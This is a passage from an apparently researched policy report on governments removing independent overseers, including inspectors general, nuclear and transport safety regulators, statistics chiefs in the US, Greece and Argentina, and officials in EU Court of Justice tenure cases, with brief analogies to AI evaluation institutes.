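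It is harder to tell whether the inspectors general now issue fewer reports. The complaint gives the number of reports that some offices issued under the dismissed officials, and dividing that number by the officials' months in post gives a monthly rate. Pasternak gives staff numbers from federal employment data.

| Inspector general's office | Reports per month before the dismissals | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2026 | Change in staff |
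|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | about 27 | 423 | 366 | −13% |
| Veterans Affairs | about 24 | 1,179 | 990 | −16% |
| Health and Human Services | about 13 | 1,544 | 1,359 | −12% |
| Defense | about 11 | 1,874 | 1,616 | −14% |

Nobody seems to have published a matching count of reports since the dismissals. The staff cuts suggest that output will fall, but the whole federal workforce was shrinking, so they do not prove that anyone singled out these offices. An early count could also mislead, because audits take a long time and a successor's first reports may be mostly a predecessor's work. And an office could publish as many reports as before while avoiding subjects that would embarrass the department.

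### Acting heads and blocked files

Acting inspectors general have even less protection. The President may replace one with any employee of an inspector general's office, as Government Executive explains. René Rocque became acting inspector general of the Education Department after Trump dismissed her superior. On 23 May 2025 she told Congress that the department was withholding documents and interviews from her office's inquiry into staff cuts. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later.

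In a similar case, Trump removed Joe Allen, the acting inspector general of William Pulte's housing agency, in November 2025. According to media reports that Pasternak cites, Allen had been preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. Pulte had made the accusation against Lisa Cook, and Reuters reported that he bypassed the agency's inspector general when he sent such accusations to prosecutors.

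The notice rule does not cover money or access either. In autumn 2025 the administration withheld funds from the council that coordinates inspectors general, which had to furlough 25 employees and take whistleblower websites offline. The administration released some of the money after pressure from Congress, including Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins.

Joseph Cuffari, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, was one of the two Cabinet-department inspectors general whom Trump had kept. In March 2026 he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. It had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, and he said its refusals in one case were holding up a criminal investigation with national security implications. Because nobody had removed Cuffari, the notice rule did not apply, and he had to report the obstruction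 to Congress himself.

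## What happened to safety regulators and statisticians who reported unwelcome findings?

Inspectors general mostly examine the government they work for, but safety regulators and statisticians can upset a government just by measuring something it would like to be different, such as a reactor's backup power or the number of new jobs. To judge whether a government removed one of them on a pretext, it helps to know what the official found, what protected the post, what reason the government gave, and what evidence suggests another reason. What happened afterward to the official and to the body's work also matters.

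### Linda Keen and the Chalk River reactor

In January 2001, Linda Keen became president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses nuclear sites. She later testified to a parliamentary committee that she was a scientist by training and had led science organisations for about 30 years.

The Commission licensed a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, which made isotopes that hospitals use to diagnose and treat patients. The licence required the operator, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, to connect two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply so that water would keep flowing if the normal power failed. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, it emerged that the pumps were not connected to this supply. *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (Hughes, 2009), the Federal Court's ruling on Keen's dismissal, describes what happened next.

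The operator proposed restarting with one pump connected. The Commission replied that this would require a licence change, and therefore a hearing and an adequate safety case. The operator dropped the idea and then revived it. Isotopes were running short, and on 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked Keen to hold a hearing immediately. She answered that she was still waiting for an application and could hold a fast hearing once it arrived. The operator promised its paperwork for 13 December, but on 12 December Parliament passed a law letting the reactor run for 120 days despite those licence conditions.

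On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen that these events cast doubt on her judgement and that he might recommend her removal as president. She replied with an eight-page letter and a 27-page account of the events, and asked for an independent review. A week after her reply, on 15 January 2008, the cabinet removed her for failing to show leadership or act in time.

The government argued, with some force, that the shutdown "was threatening to cause a national and international health crisis", according to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*. A shortage of isotopes harms patients at once, while an earthquake that cuts the reactor's power may never come, and elected politicians can reasonably claim the right to weigh the two risks. But Parliament had already weighed them about five weeks before the dismissal, so removing Keen did nothing for the patients.

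Lunn also blamed the Commission for not changing its approach after a cabinet directive of 10 December, which ordered it to consider patients who depend on isotopes. But Keen received the directive only at 11 a.m. on 11 December, and the government introduced its bill that afternoon. There is also some evidence of another motive. According to Moll's *Putting Commerce Before Safety in the Nuclear Industry*, a highly critical account, Prime Minister Stephen Harper accused Keen of being a partisan of the rival Liberal Party.

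The government openly objected to how Keen had handled the shutdown, so this isn't a classic case of pretext. People disagree about whether holding an operator to its licence was a failure of leadership or simply her job.

Keen was a member of the Commission "during good behaviour", which meant that the cabinet could remove her only for cause, but she was its president "at pleasure". Hughes let her removal as president stand because someone who serves at pleasure is owed only notice and a chance to reply. He also held that a court could not question the cabinet's statement that it had carefully considered her answer. He wrote that if she had been president during good behaviour, the process would have shown "a clear lack of fairness", because the government had neither given her adequate grounds nor held an independent inquiry. He thought her letter adequately rebutted any suggestion of bad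 behaviour.

The cabinet never tried to remove her from the protected post. She resigned from it in September 2008, writing that the government had in effect dismissed her, and lost her case the following April. A month after the ruling, a leak shut the reactor down again, for over a year. The leak was a different fault, so it doesn't settle who was right about the pumps.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Christopher Hanson

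Trump nominated Christopher Hanson to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2020, and Biden later made him chair. Hanson's second term was due to run until 30 June 2029, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The President could remove him only for cause, as *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson* pointed out.

On 13 June 2025 Trent Morse, a White House personnel official, emailed Hanson that his position was "terminated effective immediately". Morse gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, told NPR that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", and that the President may remove people who exercise his authority. The White House thus removed Hanson openly, without stating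 a cause. Kelly gave a reason why a president might want a different commissioner, but her remark contains no accusation of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance against Hanson.

No single finding by Hanson obviously provoked his dismissal. The month before, Trump had ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's safety rules and cuts to its staff, as part of a plan to build many more reactors. Republicans later argued that the White House had good reason to remove Hanson because he had allegedly slow-walked reactor approvals (Portuondo, 2025, *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*). Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said the administration fires commissioners whom it sees as "focusing too much on safety". The two sides could be describing the same behaviour, since a careful review takes time. If Hanson had delayed applications for no good reason, that might have counted as neglect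 of duty, but the White House never brought that charge and so never had to prove it.

By September 2025 another NRC commissioner had left, and two of the remaining three told senators that Trump could fire them if they obstructed his plans for faster approvals, Gardner reported. *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions* (Portuondo and Camacho, 2025) identifies both as Democrats. One, Matthew Marzano, acknowledged "pressure" from the administration but said it would not lead the NRC to license an unsafe reactor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*. At a later hearing, David Wright, a Republican who had chaired the NRC under Trump, said that commissioners weigh their words "for fear of being fired", Legis1 reports.

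However, the dismissal did not silence them. At a hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) in May, Marzano warned that the NRC might be letting "schedule pressure" drive outcomes. Bradley Crowell, the other Democrat, called the NRC's shrinking resources and growing workload "an unsustainable dynamic". Neither would have said this in public if he had thought any criticism would cost him his post.

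The NRC has changed a great deal since Hanson left. Ho Nieh, whom Trump chose to replace him, now chairs it. Nieh confirmed at the hearing that the NRC sends draft rules to the White House's regulatory review office without a public vote, so outsiders cannot see which commissioners objected. A three-person steering committee, with one member on loan from outside the NRC, manages the rewriting of the rules, and no commissioner attends its meetings. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse feared a "shadow commission". Nieh denied this, saying commissioners make their own decisions and may depart from the committee's recommendations. He also defended the cuts as a way to drop work that adds nothing to safety. Crowell told Legis1's hearing that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 replacements had been hired.

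In September 2026 two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked Nieh to justify changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. They focused on a proposal to replace the requirement that nuclear operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Rowe (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* that the NRC maintains the proposal would still give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

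Trump ordered the new rules before he removed Hanson, and a commission that still included Hanson might have adopted most of them, so the dismissal alone doesn't explain all this. But it probably made voting no riskier for commissioners.

### Removals at the transport and mine safety boards

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. On 5 May 2025 Morse emailed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, to end his appointment, and again gave no grounds. Brown had the same for-cause protection as Hanson, and his term ran until the end of 2026. According to Carrier Management (2025), the White House confirmed the removal but did not explain it, and the board had nearly 1,250 active cases at the time, including the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington.

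Nobody has linked Brown's removal to a finding. He alleged racial discrimination. He was the board's only Black member, and he argued that Trump had removed Black commissioners across the government while leaving others in place. The administration replied that the President had acted within his rights and that the for-cause rule was unconstitutional, according to Fortune (2025).

Brown sued in June 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026), the Senate voted 50 to 45 to confirm John DeLeeuw, an airline executive, to Brown's seat. Brown then brought a second case to oust DeLeeuw. Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both cases on 31 October 2026. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, she held that NTSB members wield executive power, so after *Slaughter* Congress cannot shield them from removal.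 She rejected the discrimination claim because Brown's firing was neutral on its face, but left him free to bring the claim again. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw* records that she dismissed the second case for the same reasons. Neither docket showed an appeal by mid-November.

This makes it less likely that investigators will keep their protection from dismissal. The NTSB's safety recommendations are not binding. However, it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, so a body that only tests and reports could still try to argue that its case is different.

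In March 2026 Trump removed a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, this time from his own party. Inman had been the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision. He said on a Sunday that the White House had fired him that Friday without explanation. The next day a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, cited reports of Inman drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called the dismissal "a political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*).

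This case is disputed, no neutral fact-finder seems to have investigated it, and outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. An accusation that appears only after the dismissal becomes news deserves some suspicion, but an employer may also keep quiet at first to spare someone embarrassment. The attendance charge, at least, would be easy to check, because the board's own records should show whether Inman missed half the meetings. If he didn't, the other charges would look weaker too.

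The removals have also reached smaller bodies. In May 2026 Moshe Marvit sued over his dismissal from the commission that hears appeals in mine safety disputes, where the law listed the same three grounds for removal (Bloomberg Government, *Mine Safety Review Commissioner Sues Trump Over Termination*, 2026). After *Slaughter*, law professor Joel Eisen said that no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing a member of the federal energy regulator over a disagreement (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026). Ari Peskoe of Harvard was more cautious, noting that the Court had not explicitly ended that agency's protection and that a dismissed commissioner might still sue. Brown's defeat suggests that such a suit would fail.

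### The attempt to close the Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical disasters but cannot fine companies or write rules, so it is closer than the NRC to an overseer that only reports. On paper, its members serve five-year terms and can be removed only for cause, but neither rule protects the board itself from abolition.

In his 2026 budget proposal, Trump asked Congress to close the board. The administration argued that the board duplicated work by the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator, and that it recommended policies it had no power to carry out. Trump had also proposed abolishing the board in his first term, and Congress had refused. Congress refused again in January 2026 by passing a spending law that kept the board funded.

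No particular investigation explains the proposal, which may have been meant only to save money. But the claim that the board duplicates the two agencies' work is weak in one respect. The agencies enforce their own rules, while the board can find that a disaster happened because those rules were inadequate. An agency investigating its own rules would have a reason to avoid that conclusion. The motive remains disputed, and the board survived because the President did not control its budget.

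### Erika McEntarfer and the July job figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming that the figures were rigged to make him and other Republicans look bad. He did not need cause to remove her, because the statute sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal.

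When Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer as commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, he accused her of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help the Democrats. The evidence against the charge is strong. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner sees them only once they are finished. Revisions are routine because many employers return the survey late. In August 2024, the bureau announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, and a bureau trying to help the Democrats would have had reason to wait until after the vote. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

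The White House had a better point about accuracy. It published a list of large revisions, and Kevin Hassett, who would later sit on the committee investigating Lisa Cook, said the President wanted his own people at the bureau to make the numbers more reliable. The early estimates had been poor. In February 2026 the bureau compared its survey with tax records and cut its count of jobs for March 2025 by almost 900,000. But it also cut its estimate of job growth for the rest of 2025, when Trump was president. Since the early estimates overstated jobs under presidents of both parties, the error looks like a fault in the method. That might justify replacing a commissioner who neglected it, but it is no evidence of rigging.

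This is the strongest American case, but Trump may have believed what he said. A sincere but baseless accusation is not strictly a pretext, though the next commissioner will still learn from it that reporting unwelcome findings can lead to dismissal.

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a harsh critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September. Meanwhile, a career official ran the bureau, which continued to publish bad news. Its next report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. McEntarfer did not get her post back, but her staff seem to have kept counting jobs the same way.

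### Andreas Georgiou and the Greek deficit

Greece had a history of unreliable budget figures when Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, took over its statistics office in August 2010. That November his office put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national income, up from an earlier estimate of 13.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had repeatedly questioned Greece's earlier figures, but it accepted Georgiou's without reservation, both then and in later years.

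Georgiou served his full five-year term under a new law that made the office independent. But prosecutors began investigating him in 2011 and charged him in 2013 with inflating the deficit and so harming the state, an offence that could bring a long prison sentence. His accusers, including former members of the office's board, said he had wrongly counted the debts of public enterprises and so helped to justify harsher austerity. Judges cleared him more than once, but the case kept restarting, and the main charge lasted until 2019.

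A smaller charge succeeded in 2017, when a Greek court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without first letting the office's board vote on them. The country's Supreme Court upheld it the next year. He argued that the European code for official statistics makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for its methods and releases. That is surely right as a matter of statistics, because a board cannot settle the size of a deficit by majority vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that his hearing had been unfair, because the Greek court had not explained why it would not refer a question of EU law to the EU's own court. It did not rule on his guilt. Greek courts also ordered him to pay damages to a former colleague over a statement in which he had defended the figures.

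Greek governments answered criticism of the case by saying that their courts were independent. The motive is hard to assess because there was no single minister whose emails might reveal it. Several prosecutors and judges took part over many years, and some of them may have been sincere. Eurostat's approval is strong evidence that the main accusation was false, but people still dispute whether those who pursued it knew that.

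### Argentina's price index

In early 2007 Argentina's commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, wanted to know which shops supplied prices for the official inflation figure. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index at the national statistics office, refused to tell him because the law required that information to be kept secret. The government replaced her with an official closer to Moreno. The official inflation figure then fell well below the price increases shoppers were seeing.

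There is very strong evidence that the government's stated reason, correcting a faulty index, was a pretext. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they rose by more than 20% a year from 2007 to 2011, while the official rate averaged about 8%. A better method might change an inflation rate by a point or two, but hardly by twelve. The government also had an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure, because it reduced what the government paid on its inflation-linked bonds. In 2024 a federal court convicted Moreno over the manipulation.

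In 2011 Moreno's department also fined private forecasters, including Bevacqua, for publishing their own estimates, claiming their methods were unsound. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, which it had never done to any country before. The figures became credible again only after a new government took office in December 2015 and suspended the index while it built another. The new government brought Bevacqua back but dismissed her within three months, after a dispute over how quickly the new index could be ready.

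### Did outside checks help?

| Case | Stated reason | Outside check on the finding | Evidence of pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | Slow response to the isotope shortage | None, though she asked for one | Disputed |
| Hanson | No formal cause | None | Open removal without a stated cause |
| Brown | None | No finding at issue | Open removal without a stated cause |
| Inman | Misconduct, alleged afterwards | No finding at issue | Disputed |
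| Chemical Safety Board | Duplication of other agencies | No finding at issue | Disputed |
| McEntarfer | Rigged job figures | Tax records, months later | Strong, unless Trump believed the charge |
| Georgiou | Inflated deficit | Eurostat, at the time | Main charge unfounded, motive disputed |
| Bevacqua | Faulty price index | Online prices and the IMF, years later | Strong |

Outside checks helped to establish the truth in all three statistical cases, but none restored an official to a post while it still mattered. This was partly because of timing. The tax records that could have been used to check McEntarfer's figures took months to arrive, while a president can dismiss someone in an afternoon. Eurostat approved Georgiou's figures before he was accused, which may well have helped him finish his term and defeat the main charge. The approval did not protect him from a charge about procedure,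 because Eurostat can confirm a deficit figure but cannot settle whether a board should have voted on it.

Safety officials are worse off than statisticians because their judgments are harder to check. Anyone with enough data can recalculate an inflation rate, but no second set of records shows whether Keen was right to insist on both pumps. The nearest equivalent would have been a quick review by foreign nuclear regulators. Keen suggested an independent international review before the cabinet removed her. A failed test of an AI model falls between these two cases. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it has access to the model, but people may still disagree about how much risk the result implies.

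Legal protection against dismissal worked somewhat better outside the United States than inside it. Keen lost the post she held at pleasure but kept the one with for-cause protection until she resigned, and Georgiou served out his fixed term. Hanson and Brown had similar protection by statute, but the President dismissed them anyway, and the ruling in *Slaughter* later supported him. The difference is more between constitutions than statutes, and the comparison includes only two foreign cases.

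The cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous when something went wrong. Statistical offices publish disappointing figures every month, and their heads almost always keep their jobs. A minister who considers dismissing a regulator but decides the law makes it too much trouble leaves no record to count.

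## What do European rulings and cross-country studies show about tenure protections?

The government of an EU country that removes an overseer early may have to defend its decision before judges it does not control. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the removal of a central bank governor, a data protection supervisor and two telecoms regulators, and on the independence of a team of rail accident investigators.

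### The suspended governor of Latvia's central bank

Ilmārs Rimšēvičs was governor of the Bank of Latvia until December 2019, and therefore sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. EU law gives such governors a term of at least five years. A state may remove them only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or have committed serious misconduct. Either the governor or the ECB can challenge the removal directly before the Court of Justice. Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, welcomes the ECB's right to sue because protection then doesn't depend on whether the governor is willing to sue.

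In February 2018 Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office arrested Rimšēvičs on suspicion of taking a bribe to help a private bank, Trasta Komercbanka. It released him but banned him from working as governor, demanded a surety and told him not to leave the country without permission. He and the ECB both sued.

Latvia argued that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs, since only its parliament could dismiss a governor. It added that his deputy had the same legal protection and could do the work. This is reasonable, because an equally independent deputy makes a suspension less harmful to the office. But the Court treated the ban as a removal. Latvia had indicated that it might lift the ban depending on how Rimšēvičs behaved, which would have given the authorities leverage over him. The ban could also have lasted 22 months, roughly until his term ended. And if the Court could not review temporary bans, a government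 could impose one after another.

The ECB argued that, except in unusual circumstances, Latvia needed a criminal conviction before it could remove the governor of its central bank. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) reports that the Court required only "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct and left the question of guilt to the Latvian courts. The Court also accepted that a state may have to suspend a governor to stop him obstructing an investigation.

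Latvia did not meet even this standard. It offered no evidence in its written case and at first claimed that its criminal procedure rules kept the investigation confidential. At the hearing, the Court's president asked for the documents behind the suspension. Latvia sent 44, but the Court found nothing in them to support the accusations. Latvia later offered more evidence without specifying what it was, and the Court refused it.

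On 26 February 2019, a year after the suspension, the Court annulled the ban on Rimšēvičs working as governor. According to Smits, the advocate general who advised the Court had recommended that it only declare the ban unlawful, which would have left Latvia to lift it. The annulment took effect without any action by Latvia, and LETA's *Sometimes You Must Lose A Battle to Win the War* reported that Rimšēvičs was back at work the next morning. He stayed until his term ended ten months later.

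### The bribery conviction

A Latvian court found Rimšēvičs guilty of bribery in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). Riga Regional Court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, as Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reported. He denies the charges and said that day he would appeal again. Prosecutors were waiting for the full judgment before deciding whether to appeal too, according to nra.lv's *Arī otrās instances tiesa lemj, ka Rimšēvicam un Martinsonam jāsēž cietumā* (2026).

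LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča* sets out the prosecution's account. In 2010 a shareholder of Trasta Komercbanka offered Rimšēvičs a paid holiday in Kamchatka, Russia, for help with Latvia's bank supervisor. In 2012 the shareholder approached him again, and Rimšēvičs asked for €500,000, half before the supervisor's decision and half after it. He advised the bank on how to answer the supervisor's questions, but the supervisor made some decisions that hurt the bank, so he received only the first €250,000, in cash.

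The case against him has some weaknesses. It began with a report from two representatives of the bank who said they had paid the bribes and escaped prosecution because they came forward. The trial court asked the police to investigate one of the two for giving false testimony in court. Rimšēvičs says that investigators forced statements out of two detained witnesses at night, and that the courts refused to hear more than ten defence witnesses. Still, two courts have examined the evidence and found him guilty.

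If the Latvian courts are right, the Court of Justice put a corrupt governor back in office, but it may still have correctly judged the evidence it had. Jēkabs Straume, the head of the Anti-Corruption Office, said he had expected to lose because the prosecutor had decided not to submit the necessary evidence. He called this "a deliberate attempt to protect the investigation", LETA reported. Rimšēvičs has asked why Latvia never gave the Court of Justice the evidence that Latvian courts later found sufficient.

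A lower standard of proof would hardly have helped Latvia, because it had submitted almost nothing that could meet any standard. The Court could have upheld the suspension only by taking the state's word for it. If it had done that, any government could suspend a central bank governor just by opening a criminal investigation.

However, the ruling forced Latvia to choose between revealing its evidence during an investigation and letting the suspect return to work. A court could make this choice easier by reading sensitive evidence in private, though an official cannot properly answer evidence that he has not seen. Another option is a temporary replacement. In July 2018, earlier in the same case, the Court's vice-president ordered Latvia to let Rimšēvičs appoint someone to take his place on the ECB's Governing Council while the case continued. This filled Latvia's seat without putting a bribery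 suspect in it. An AI evaluation institute could similarly keep publishing under a protected deputy while its director is under investigation, as long as the minister does not choose the deputy.

### Hungary replaces its data protection supervisor

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. The law allowed his term to end early only for a few listed reasons, such as death, resignation, a conflict of interest or a serious failure to do the job. Two-thirds of parliament also had to approve, unless he died or resigned. Hungary ended his term on 31 December 2011 without using any of these grounds, through the transitional rules for its new constitution. The constitution took effect the next day and replaced his office with a new authority. The President appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the new authority for nine years, on the Prime Minister's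 proposal.

Hungary said that it had changed its model of supervision, and that Jóri disagreed with the new model and did not want to lead it. Hungary may have had another motive, since Jóri had led prominent investigations into how the government handled personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA*. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Hungary to court in June 2012 but did not have to prove that motive.

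EU law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary took this to mean only that nobody may tell an authority how to decide its cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). It reasoned that an authority that fears losing its post early may fall into "prior compliance", giving the government what it wants without being asked. A state must therefore let a supervisor serve the full term unless it removes them under rules that were already in force.

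The Court accepted that Hungary could reorganise its supervision. But the old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one took over Jóri's open files. Hungary could have arranged for him to finish his term under the new system, but did not. This approach is useful against pretext because a court doesn't have to decide whether the government sincerely wanted a reform. It can compare the tasks of the two bodies and check when the term was due to end.

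Hungary objected that this reasoning would also rule out second terms, since a supervisor hoping for reappointment has a similar reason to please the government. The Court did not answer this directly. A single term, which the Venice Commission recommends for ombudsmen, would avoid the problem. Peers (2014) adds that a supervisor may worry about finding work afterwards, and that a government could press private companies not to hire someone who had displeased it.

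Jóri won but did not get his post back. The ruling came in April 2014, 27 months after he left office and less than six months before his term would have ended. In this kind of case, the Court only declares that a state has broken EU law, and the state must then decide how to comply. Hungary argued that reinstating Jóri would mean dismissing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat the offence. The Court refused to limit the effects of its ruling to protect Péterfalvi's term, and Privacy Laws & Business took this to imply that Jóri should return, but Péterfalvi stayed in office.

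### Spain merges its regulators

Spain's case was harder because the reform was much larger. In 2013, Spain merged its competition authority and several sector regulators into one body, the National Commission for Markets and Competition. Bernardo Lorenzo, who chaired the telecoms regulator, lost his post although his six-year term ran until 2017, according to Competition Policy International (2016). Xabier Ormaetxea, a member of its council, also lost his post. Both sued, and Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed their removal.

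EU telecoms law said that a state could dismiss the head of a regulator only if the person no longer met conditions that national law had laid down in advance. Spain ended two men's terms early because it had merged its regulators, and it accused neither man of misconduct. In October 2016, in *Ormaetxea Garai*, the Court of Justice ruled that a state may merge its regulators if the new body is competent and independent, but that the merger alone could not justify ending the two men's terms. Spain also needed rules to keep such dismissals from endangering the regulator's independence, such as a transition that let members finish their terms.

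A merger of regulators can hide a motive much as a mass dismissal can. *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) reports that the competition authority abolished in the reform had imposed fines of over €450 million in its last year. Some companies therefore had a reason to welcome its end, but that is not evidence that the government merged the regulators because of the fines. Under the Court's rule, the two telecoms regulators did not need such evidence.

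The ruling did not put either man back in office. According to Competition Policy International's *Spain illegal dismissals pose threat to restructuring at CNMC*, the Spanish court still had to decide whether to give them posts in the new body, declare their dismissals void or award them compensation. Three years had passed, their old regulator no longer existed, and other people were doing the work in the new body.

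### Poland's rail accident investigators

The Polish case concerned an EU directive that required each state to have a body that investigates serious rail accidents and is independent of the companies that run the tracks and trains. According to the announcement *Railway safety*, the European Commission complained that Polish law did not guarantee this independence. Nobody had lost a post, but Poland's transport minister could appoint and dismiss the investigators, and also controlled the state company that managed the tracks. If bad maintenance caused a crash, the investigators would have to blame a company that answered to the same minister as they did.

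In June 2018 the Court of Justice found that Poland had not made the investigators sufficiently independent of the track company. The Commission did not have to show that the minister had ever interfered with an investigation, so it could bring its case before anyone had dismissed an investigator. An AI evaluation institute would be in a similar position if its minister also ran a government programme to build or buy the models it tests.

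### Counting how often governors lose their jobs

Because most removals never reach a court, economists have tried to measure central bank independence by counting how often each country replaces its governor. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, studied 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each country's central bank law, including the rules on the governor's term and dismissal, and calculated the average number of new governors per year. The rate ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, or one new governor every 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, or nearly one every year.

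Among industrial countries, those whose central banks had stronger legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the score for legal independence did not predict inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors did. One plausible explanation is that some governments ignored the law, so governors' actual time in office was a better guide to their independence.

Later research weakened the second finding. De Haan and Kooi (2000), in *Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?*, studied 82 developing countries in the 1980s and found that turnover was related to inflation only when the sample included countries with very high inflation. A government may also dismiss a governor because prices are rising, so inflation could cause turnover rather than the reverse. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) tested this in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*,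 using data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to be replaced in a given year when inflation was high, the country was politically unstable, there was an election or more of the term had passed. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on dismissals, turnover was no longer a statistically significant predictor of inflation.

Who replaces the governor may matter more. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, separated early removals from ordinary departures and checked whether the new governor was a government ally. They found higher inflation after a government removed a governor early and appointed an ally. A simple turnover rate doesn't capture this, because it counts on-time retirements and forced removals alike.

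### Why a low turnover rate can mislead

A country may have few dismissals because the law protects its officials, or because its officials never do anything that would make a government want to dismiss them. The chance of a dismissal in a given year is roughly

chance of a serious clash × chance that the government then tries to dismiss × chance that it succeeds.

Suppose that in one country the governor clashes with the government in half of all years. The government tries to dismiss the governor after 40% of clashes, but the law stops nine attempts in ten. The chance of a dismissal in any year is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. In a second country the law offers no protection, so every attempt succeeds, but the governors are obedient and clash with the government in only 5% of years. The annual chance there is also 2% (0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.02).

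With these invented numbers, a researcher who counted only dismissals could not distinguish a country with a strong law from one with timid governors. Weak protection may itself make governors timid, which was the Court's concern about "prior compliance" in the Hungarian case. If so, a country could weaken its law without any increase in dismissals.

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards for signs of political pressure. About 10% of the banks faced such pressure in an average year, usually to loosen monetary policy, and those that did tended to have higher inflation. Unlike a count of dismissals, this method can detect pressure on a governor who keeps the job. However, it misses anything politicians say in private, and it would not identify a governor who complies without being pressured.

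### Do independent regulators behave independently?

Most technical overseers are more like regulators than central bankers. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) compared the legal independence of regulatory agencies in Western Europe with their actual independence from politics, estimated from data on the agencies' chief executives. Agencies with more independence in law also had more in practice. The rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a policy change also mattered. This fits the difference between the Latvian and Hungarian cases, where the result depended heavily on what a court could do about a breach.

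The study cannot show that the legal protections caused the independence, because a government that respects its regulators may be more willing to write protections into law and would probably have left the regulators alone anyway. Like the studies of governors, it also did not test whether governments' stated reasons for removing people were true, so it cannot show how common pretextual removals are.

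*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined 700 senior appointees to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the top jobs in agencies with greater legal independence, probably because a government that cannot easily dismiss or instruct a regulator has more to gain from choosing a loyal one. Protection from dismissal can then keep that person in office after the government has lost an election.

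## What has happened to public officials who assess AI?

Governments set up the first public bodies to test advanced AI models in late 2023, so there are few departures to study. The US body has been unusually turbulent. In about three years it has had three names and two directors have left. Accounts differ on whether another appointee lost the job after four days or never formally started it.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

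The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025, a year after her appointment and soon after President Trump took office.

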